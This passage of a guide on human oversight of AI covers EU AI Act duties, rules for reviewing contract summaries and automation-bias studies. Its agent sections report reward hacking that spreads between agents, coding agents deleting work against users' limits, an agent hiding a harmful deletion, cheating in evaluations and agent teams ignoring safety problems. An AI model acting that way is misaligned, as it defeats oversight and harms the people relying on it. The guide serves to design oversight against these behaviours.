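The EU's AI Act requires some of this knowledge for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and medical devices. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 13* covers the instructions that a provider must supply. They have to be concise, complete, correct and clear, and they must state:

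- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy the provider has tested and users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people and what input data it needs;
- the human oversight measures, and how to interpret the output;
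- necessary maintenance, including software updates.

These instructions can help a deployer start a failure map but will not complete it. The provider has to report known and foreseeable problems, but it may never have tested the system on cases like the deployer's.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected performance and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive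 this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. The physicians in the 2025 trial had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, and the letter writers noticed that their assistant made mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, calls the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about design and working conditions, which can cause the bias too.

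The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. None of the three articles specifies how much competence is enough or requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

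These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An employer that ranks job applicants with AI therefore has about a year to prepare, and a hospital with an AI-equipped scanner has about 20 months.

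## Training overseers and designing the review

A failure map may contain dozens of slices, each with its own error rate and range. A lawyer with 15 minutes to check a contract summary can't work from that, so someone has to turn the map into a few rules she can apply to the contract.

### From a failure map to rules

A useful rule includes a condition the overseer can recognise, the error to expect and a check that would expose it. In the table below, the first rule comes from the legal department's tests. For the other two, we assume that later tests confirmed two more patterns.

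| If the contract… | Expect… | Then… |
|---|---|---|
| has an amendment | a term from the original contract that the amendment replaced | list every amendment in the file, and compare the notice period, renewal date and liability cap with the latest one |
| is a scan of a paper original | a misread digit in a date or an amount | compare each figure with the image of the page |
| puts its liability cap in a schedule | a summary with no cap, or the wrong one | open the schedule and find the figure |

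For each check, the lawyer consults the contract, because a wrong summary usually reads as well as a right one. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) similarly recommend telling people whether and how to override the AI, keeping the description easy to remember, and describing only common or serious failures.

Two measures help to show whether a rule is too broad or too detailed. They come from Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*:

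coverage = wrong outputs that match the rule / all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs that match the rule / right outputs that match it

Suppose the department tries three versions of the amendment rule on its first sample of 600 contracts, which had 30 serious errors. The figures for amended contracts come from that sample, and the others are invented for comparison.

| Rule | Contracts that match | Errors among them | Coverage | Error ratio |
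|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take care with complex contracts" | 300 | 27 | 90% | 0.10 |
| "Check contracts with amendments" | 60 | 18 | 60% | 0.43 |
| "Check Lisbon contracts with three or more amendments, the last of which changes the notice period" | 4 | 3 | 10% | 3.0 |

The first rule covers nearly all the errors but requires the lawyers to check half the contracts, and ten out of every eleven summaries they check will be right. The lawyers will also disagree about which contracts are complex. The third rule is nearly always worth following when it applies, but it rarely applies, so the department would need many more like it to cover most of the errors. It is also based on only four cases, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

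Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means one wrong output in three. They add that a lower ratio can justify a rule where errors are costly. For example, the amendment rule's ratio is only 0.28 on the department's second, more trustworthy sample, but each check is still expected to save far more than it costs.

Counterexamples can show how to reword a rule. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote a program that describes a group of cases, then looks for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside it that do not. One group was photographs of empty highways at night. The first description did not mention that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After comparing the group with a photograph of a busy city street,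 the program added that the highway was uncongested. Likewise, if the lawyers find that the tool's errors come only from amendments that replace a clause, they should use the word "replace" in their rule.

### Teaching people where a model fails

The first experiments on teaching such rules date from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. Mozannar and colleagues asked people to decide, with help from an image-recognition model, whether blurred photographs showed a traffic light. Everyone read a card giving the model's average accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image, such as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four.

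One group also took lessons on ten kinds of image where people tended to rely on the model too much or too little. In each lesson they judged an image, learned whether they and the model had been right, and then read a description of that kind of image. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

People who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who saw only the card, 78.5% for people alone and 79.0% for the model alone. A simpler course with examples and feedback but no descriptions reached 80.4%, an improvement that could be due to chance. In the researchers' earlier work, only half of the participants correctly worked out a model's weak areas from examples, so it seems sensible to state the rule outright.

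The lessons did not help people answer multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects with GPT-3.5 as their assistant. People scored 74.4% after seven lessons and 75.0% without them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was less to gain because the model was so much better than the people, scoring 73% alone while people alone scored 53%. The model's explanations also often expressed doubt, which may already have warned people about some of its errors.

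Cabrera and colleagues put their descriptions on the screen beside the cases they applied to. They had 225 people classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, satellite images by type of landscape, and birds by species. The AI's answers, which the researchers made up in advance, were right for 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. Some participants saw a warning about the AI's low accuracy whenever a case came from a weak group.

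People who saw the warnings did better on both the reviews and the birds than people without AI, but their overall accuracy was not clearly higher on either task than that of people who had the AI without warnings. The warnings helped people tell two kinds of woodpecker apart, which they could do well until the AI misled them, but made no detectable difference on the weak groups of reviews. Since a review was either genuine or fake, reversing the AI's answer in the weaker group would have been right four times out of five. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong, which is a good reason for a rule to include a check.

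Stringham and colleagues returned to the multiple-choice questions to find out why the lessons had failed. They found teachable patterns. In mathematics, for example, GPT-3.5's error ratio was above 0.5 in every subject. But the 2023 program's descriptions of known patterns were not very accurate, scoring at best about 3.3 out of 5. Giving another language model the list of wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better.

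They also thought that the accuracy of people's answers was the wrong measure, because a person may realise that the model will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. They instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question, before and after studying the descriptions from 2023. Eighteen became better at anticipating failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). Accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. It fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they did not fit.

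This is encouraging but weak evidence. Participants answered the same questions twice, and there was no untaught comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain. Most subjects must have had only one or two questions each. The new measure also suits some jobs better than others. Anticipating failure is enough for a lawyer who can pass a risky contract to a colleague, but a lawyer who has to correct the summary herself must also find the right answer.

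None of these experiments varied the number of rules, so they do not show how many a person can apply. Ten lessons helped with traffic lights and seven did not help with the quiz, which suggests that the number of lessons was not what mattered most. An organisation could reasonably start with three to five rules and let software flag any condition it can detect, such as an amendment in the file. The overseer would then have to remember the checks, but only those conditions that the software would miss.

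Rules will also miss many errors, perhaps more as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns for GPT-3.5 that met their minimum ratio and together covered 38% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, they found one, which covered 11%. Overseers who learn only the rules could start to assume that everything else is safe.

Training should include summaries with errors that no rule covers, and contracts where a rule seems to apply but does not. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, also recommends practice with deliberately wrong AI recommendations.

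### What the screen can do

Many products display a general warning that the AI can be wrong. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which they believed came from ChatGPT. They switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. These students were already reluctant to follow the AI, so a warning could not have made them much more cautious. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Users also can't learn from a general warning which outputs to doubt.

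A confidence display is meant to direct attention to doubtful outputs. It also counteracts language models' tendency to sound confident. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people take unqualified statements as confident ones, and training can reinforce this style because human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right. Research has found that some formats for displaying uncertainty help and others don't. The display can do harm when a model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, a problem Rabanser and colleagues found in some recent models. A lawyer who sees a high score on a wrong summary may then skip the check that would have exposed the error.

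An explanation can help a careful overseer catch some errors, but a coherent explanation of a wrong answer makes the error more persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and found that explanations made them more likely to rely on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

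Explanations of images have similar problems. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* studied radiographers and students who saw an AI's diagnosis and heatmaps showing which parts of an X-ray influenced that diagnosis. The feedback helped overall, but the heatmaps tended to make people unsure of their own diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among radiographers.

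**Links to evidence.** A link lets the overseer compare a claim with its source. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. No other feature they added did both. But a link helps only if people open it and it leads to the right source. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on sources, and others in which AI tools gave inaccurate or invented ones. The screen should also list the contract's amendments beside the linked clause, since an amendment may have replaced it.

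Flagging an AI's known weak spots on screen saves the overseer from having to remember a rule and notice when it applies. The evidence for flags is mixed. Mozannar and colleagues tested on-screen advice to use or ignore the AI, with a description of the kind of case. On the multiple-choice questions, people who saw this advice without taking the lessons scored 69.8%, versus 75.0% for people who had neither, and took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy could be chance. On the traffic lights, people who had both the lessons and the advice chose the AI's answer on 67% of images, up from 26% with the lessons alone. Their accuracy was 79.9%, close to the AI's own. Flags are probably safer when they describe what to look for instead of recommending whose answer to use.

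People may also stop responding to flags. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes clinics where an AI system rated clinicians' decisions red, yellow or green. Over time, the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. But those who left the most red alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end of the study, possibly because they had stopped paying attention.

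A review can ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. Designers call steps like this, which make people think before they can continue, cognitive forcing. The risk is that people then stick to their first answer. In Kıyak and colleagues' study, students answered first and kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time. Both diagnoses were plausible, so the study cannot show whether that was a mistake.

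People can also use the AI to confirm their first answer without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms before and after seeing an AI's assessment. Sometimes they changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

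Other forcing steps require reviewers to answer a question about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the work feel more demanding. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse.

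In separate interviews with 12 people, participants preferred the question about changing a step, so an organisation should not choose between such questions by asking staff which they prefer. For a contract summary, a question about assumptions might be "Which version of this clause does the summary treat as current?"

### A nudge for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) reports a randomised trial that combined several of these ideas. The 72 participants were physicians with training in AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

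The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic light in the matching colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

Reviewers graded each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the 2025 trial, which had a similar design, faulty advice on three of six cases lowered scores by 14 points. If the trials are comparable, the cues made up for about half of that loss, but the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the newer trial had no group with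 error-free advice.

This trial is the best evidence so far that a change to the screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice, and the cues would be easy to add to other tools. The trial did not test the two cues separately, so either could have produced the benefit. The score covers all six cases, so the physicians may have rejected more bad advice, made better use of good advice, or both. Other language models may be better at detecting errors inserted by a researcher than errors they would have made themselves.

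Traffic-light ratings will be less informative where errors are rarer. Suppose a rating turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights will mark actual errors, but if 2.5% are wrong, as with the department's contracts without amendments, only 17% will. Staff who see about five false alarms for every real one may soon start to ignore the red lights.

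### What overseers ask for

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found they could not finish this way, and many felt frustrated or useless.

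The groups then decided to check only some of the answers. Every group wanted to look at extreme cases, such as answers with no marks or full marks, because they expected the AI to do worse on them. Nobody had tested this, so they were relying on intuition, which a failure map is meant to replace. One group had a better reason for its choice. It wanted to find students the AI had wrongly failed, since that error would do the most harm.

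When they designed their own screens, the participants asked for:

- a clear statement of what their job was and who was responsible for the final grade;
- the AI's strengths and weaknesses, for example its accuracy or average certainty on each type of exercise;
- ways to sort and group the answers, with progress bars for small goals;
- reminders to take breaks, or to stop after a set time;
- contact with other overseers, including a place to share strange answers.

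Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it had led them back to grading everything. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Some participants wanted the AI to seem like a colleague, with a human-like name or a cartoon penguin that danced when a student answered well. That might make the work more pleasant, but in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, fewer people gave the AI all the work when it was presented more neutrally.

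The workshops recorded what a few people wanted after a short trial, so they do not show what helps overseers find errors. The requests about responsibility and workload are still worth taking seriously, because an employer can change those conditions without waiting for more research.

### Time, workload and authority

The 2,000 summaries the department plans to check will take 500 hours. If each lawyer spends no more than two hours a day on it, five lawyers will need ten weeks. A manager who wants the results in two weeks has to add lawyers or reduce the number of checks. Asking for faster checks would lower the catch rate without anyone noticing.

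A forcing step takes time too, but it may catch more errors than the checks it displaces. Suppose the lawyers write down the main terms before they open each summary, and this lengthens a check from 15 to 20 minutes. In 500 hours they could then check 1,500 summaries instead of 2,000, which would cover all 1,000 amended contracts but only 500 others. Because the checks they give up are on low-risk contracts, they would catch as many errors as before if their catch rate rose from 70% to only about 74%.

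An overseer also needs the authority to reject an output without asking the person who wants it finished. If correcting a summary takes an hour and accepting it takes a second, a lawyer with a daily quota has a reason to accept it. The department can reduce this pressure by letting her send a bad summary back for someone else to redo, and by leaving rejected summaries out of any measure of her speed. She also needs a way to record that she cannot tell whether a summary is right, because otherwise summaries she doubts will be recorded as approved.

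### A review procedure

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 77 people as they worked with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who caught and corrected it tended to read the task carefully first and to look closely at specific passages. Those who missed it were more likely to skip that first reading, copy and paste, or accept a false statement after hesitating over it. The first group's habits are sensible ones to build into a review procedure, though the study does not show that adopting them would help.

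For the contract-summary tool, a review could go in this order:

1. Software selects the contracts to check. These are the amended ones, some with high stakes or another warning sign, and a random sample of the rest. It puts them all in one queue, without labelling any as low-risk.
2. The lawyer opens the contract file before the summary and lists every amendment.
3. She writes down the notice period, renewal date and liability cap from the documents now in force.
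4. She opens the summary, compares it with her notes and applies any other rule that fits the contract. Where they differ, she goes back to the contract, since the mistake may be hers.
5. She reads the rest of the summary against the department's list of required points, looking for anything missing.
6. If she hesitates over a statement, she finds the clause behind it. If she is still unsure, she passes the summary to a second lawyer, who reads the contract before seeing her view.
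7. She approves, corrects or rejects the summary. Nobody uses it until she has done so.
8. She records any error, how serious it was, whether a rule covered it and how long the check took.
9. Each month, the person who keeps the failure map looks through these records. Errors that no rule covers become suspected patterns to test on new contracts, and rules that rarely lead to an error become candidates for rewording or removal.

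## Overseeing agents that act in many steps

A contract summary can wait until a lawyer approves it, but an agent's actions may take effect immediately. Suppose the legal department also has an AI agent handle renewals. For each contract, the agent opens the file, finds the renewal date and notice period, updates the company calendar, then drafts and emails a notice to the other party. If it misreads the notice period, the other party may receive a faulty notice before a lawyer has checked it.

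The record of the agent's actions is also long. At 50 steps per contract and 40 contracts a day, the agent takes 2,000 steps a day. A lawyer who spent 15 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to read them all, and most would be routine steps such as opening a folder.

### Errors over fifty steps

If each step has a 99% chance of going right, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all 50 go right is

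0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About 61% of runs would finish without an error, so about 16 of the day's 40 would contain at least one. Someone who checks single steps could therefore find the agent nearly perfect even though it goes wrong in about two runs out of five. If the agent got each step right 99.9% of the time, 95% of runs would be free of errors.

Errors at different steps are unlikely to be independent, because an early error affects later steps. If the agent misreads the notice period at step 5, it will put the wrong deadline in the calendar at step 20 and in the letter at step 40, even if it does nothing else wrong. Errors also cluster in difficult cases, since one bad scan can cause several. If each of 50 steps goes wrong in 1% of runs, the share of runs without errors could be anywhere from 50%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same runs.

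The 61% is still exact if 99% is the chance that a step goes right when every earlier step has gone right. But it doesn't distinguish a run with one harmless slip from a run ruined by one misread date, or account for errors that the agent notices and fixes. The department will learn more by grading the results of whole runs than by multiplying success rates for single steps.

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Labelling a cheat as rejected gave little protection, since most agents copied it anyway. An overseer who rejects an agent's work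 should probably also remove it from any record that other agents read.

### Thirty incidents with coding agents

Coding agents change files, run commands and publish code on a developer's behalf. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied how users lose control of these agents, using public reports about Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. The reports came from GitHub, where developers share code and discuss faults, and often included logs.

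Yan began with a small search and read 16 reports closely. A broader search returned 1,161 reports, which a script ranked by whether they mentioned a consequential action, a limit the user had expected, and an attempt to step in or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked reports that the first search had not covered. Each search supplied 15 of the final 30 episodes. In every episode, the agent had apparently crossed a limit the user relied on, or the user's attempt to stop it or recover had failed.

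| Why the user's belief was wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules for a folder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced limit | 5 | A user asked to see a list of old notes before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current ones |
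| The user did not know the agent could do something | 5 | The user's sign-in email address appeared in the project's history |
| The control was faulty | 3 | The agent deleted a branch, a separate line of work on the code, although the settings listed a rule against it as active |

An agent's error can spread before anyone notices it. In the case of the folder rules, the agent edited a file without loading them and put an invisible character into it. The user noticed only days later, after the damaged file had gone into the project's history and backups, so restoring the backup brought the damage back.

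The instruction about the notes had no punctuation, so the agent may have misread it. Clearer wording helps but does not guarantee that an agent will comply. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

Hidden limits can also get in the way of legitimate work. In three episodes, the software blocked actions that users had clearly authorised and gave them no way to proceed.

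No report described a user noticing the problem before the action began. Users noticed during the action in 9 episodes, soon after it in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16. The way Yan chose the episodes partly explains why no user noticed beforehand, because a user who spots a bad command and refuses it has no incident to report. So the figures don't show that asking for approval is useless.

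Users fully contained the problem in 6 episodes, partly contained it in 8, and tried and failed to contain it in another 8. One user typed "STOP", and the agent stopped editing but then reversed its changes without checking for unsaved work. Another reviewed a safety block and pressed Continue, but the task kept ending in the same way, with 15 identical terminations in the logs.

Nineteen reports described how much work recovery took, and in 18 of them it took at least a moderate amount. Sometimes it was hard to decide which record to believe. After two restarts, one user found that the latest conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had returned with a Continue button. The user did not press it, because the agent might have repeated actions that had already had real effects. Users who described changing their habits mostly stopped relying on the agent to follow rules and instead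 used mechanisms they could inspect, such as a program that checks each file change before it happens.

Yan coded every episode alone and favoured well-documented incidents, so the counts do not show how common each problem is. A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 user reports, which a language model sorted and nobody has verified. It classed 17.2% of the reports as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% of the reports severe and 79% minor or negligible. So most complaints seem to concern damage users could repair, but people who post complaints are not a random sample either.

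### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing current agents erodes the abilities overseers need.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a user wants an agent to finish a task but also has to judge whether its actions are safe. As the agent repeatedly asks for permission, she gradually stops paying attention to what she approves, which they call approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. In a study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

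Over time, someone who oversees an agent may lose the skill to do the work without it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. An operator gets less practice as a machine takes over routine work, but still has to step in when something rare and difficult happens. Someone who learns the job with an agent may never acquire the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder.

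Experiments on automation bias, including the trials with physicians, show that trained people accept wrong output. The evidence that overseeing agents causes lasting skill loss is weaker, because much of it comes from older automation or from people who used AI to do their own work. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That finding does not establish that they later wrote worse without it, or that reviewing an agent's work would have the same effect. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper itself calls it "potential". A direct test would measure how many errors the same overseers catch before and after months of supervising agents, and the paper reports no such measurement.

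One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent requires her to follow and authorise a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that better explanations won't remove the fatigue of a long session. A third objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

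They want developers to:

- have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- require explicit verification before consequential actions;
- define what the agent may do without approval;
- group related actions so that a person can review them together;
- have software check whatever needs no judgement.

Mitchell and colleagues ask employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. Overseers should not benefit from approving the output, or be penalized under their targets for reviewing carefully. Employers could also watch for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, though the researchers warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

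Most of these measures cost little and would be sensible even if lasting skill loss turned out to be small. They have not been tested together on people overseeing agents, and some could undermine others. For instance, asking for written reasons at every step would add to approval fatigue, so the department should ask for them only on a few important decisions.

### What software can watch

Automated checks can examine all 2,000 steps a day and stop a bad one before it takes effect. Many limits on the renewals agent need no legal judgement. For example, the recipient's address must match the contract, the notice must go out before the deadline, and the agent must not delete files. A working rule will catch every violation of such a limit, while a person clicking through hundreds of requests will get tired and miss some. The lawyer can then spend her time on questions that need legal judgement,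 such as whether an amendment changed the notice period.

But software checks only what somebody has specified, and the check itself may be faulty, as in three of Yan's episodes. Cheating is particularly hard to specify. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting it. Efroni builds shortcuts into test tasks so that software can reliably identify when an agent takes one. This makes tests more trustworthy but does not detect every kind of cheating in real work.

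Automation can also bring people in too late. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects companies to let agents repair faults in computer systems and call a person only when the agents fail. He predicts that in some complex incident the agents will make things worse, and people will then have to untangle the original fault from the failed repairs. That hasn't been shown, but the agent that reversed its own edits without checking for unsaved work is an example of an attempted repair adding to a problem. A limit on repair attempts would bring a person in sooner.

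### Cheating and general ability

A more capable agent does not necessarily cheat less. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

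In the December 2026 results, stronger models often cheated less, but not always. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 models are also among the strongest, and their rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both are closed commercial models, and they cheated more than any of the four open-weight models, which anyone can download.

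Small differences in these figures mean little. The plausible range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are harder to dismiss, and a buyer could not have predicted them from the models' general ability. The ranking also changes with the hazard, since Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

An agent's ability scores may include results it got by cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. An organisation choosing an agent should therefore ask for its cheating rate separately, and then test the agent on the organisation's own tasks.

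### Teams of agents

Some products divide a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts for eight coding agents.

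The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. To catch 95% of cases, a program would have to treat at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within $1,000 would limit it to treating 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

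Teams gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases that teams caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share single agents caught. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so neither a model's ability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would behave.

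Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program and how agents responded to harmful results. Agents in teams checked the whole system less often, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Users usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here that meant no agent took charge of the whole system.

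On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either. A group chat helped only partly, and only with two of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it.

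All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary office work. The experiment also tested agents, not people. Still, an organisation that uses a team of agents should test the team as a whole, because good results from a single agent may not extend to the team.

### Setting up the renewals agent

The legal department can sort the agent's actions by how easily it could undo them.

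| Action | Can the department undo it? | Limit enforced by software | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a contract | Nothing to undo | Read-only access to the contract folder | None |
| Change a calendar entry | Yes, from a saved copy | Renewal entries only | A lawyer reviews the day's changes together |
| Draft a notice | Yes | Saves to a drafts folder | None until sending |
| Send a notice | No | Address must match the contract | A lawyer approves each one |
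| Delete a file | Not reliably | No permission | Staff do it themselves |

**Checkpoints.** The lawyer now approves 40 notices a day instead of 2,000 steps. At five minutes each, the notices take three hours and 20 minutes. She opens the contract first, as in the summary review. If all 16 runs with errors produced a faulty notice and she caught 70% of them, about five faulty notices would still go out each day. The department therefore also needs to reduce the agent's errors. Selective review may be enough for calendar changes, which the department can reverse.

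A rule in an agent's permission settings may not be enforced, so before the agent starts, someone should make it attempt each forbidden action in a copy of the system with no real data and confirm that the software blocks it. Yan also recommends that the screen show what each permission covers and which part of the software enforces it.

The department also needs to know what happens when someone stops the agent, so the screen should list which actions the agent finished, which it cancelled, and which it will repeat if someone presses Continue. After two failed attempts at the same step, the agent should stop and hand the case to a named lawyer.

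Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw record of its actions, because the two sometimes differ. If the agent reports that it sent a notice on 4 March, that statement should link to the mail server's record, and the notice period should link to its source in the contract. Software can confirm that the agent sent the notice, but a lawyer has to decide whether the agent used the right clause.

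An agent that finds dates reliably may still send notices to the wrong company. The department should test separately how the agent reads contracts, changes the calendar and sends notices. The tests should include awkward cases, such as two contracts with the same company or a calendar entry that belongs to another team. Each kind of action needs enough test cases of its own, as rare types of contract did.

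The lawyers should also handle a few renewals each month from start to finish without the agent. This keeps them in practice, so they can take over if the department has to switch the agent off.

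## Testing the oversight and keeping it current

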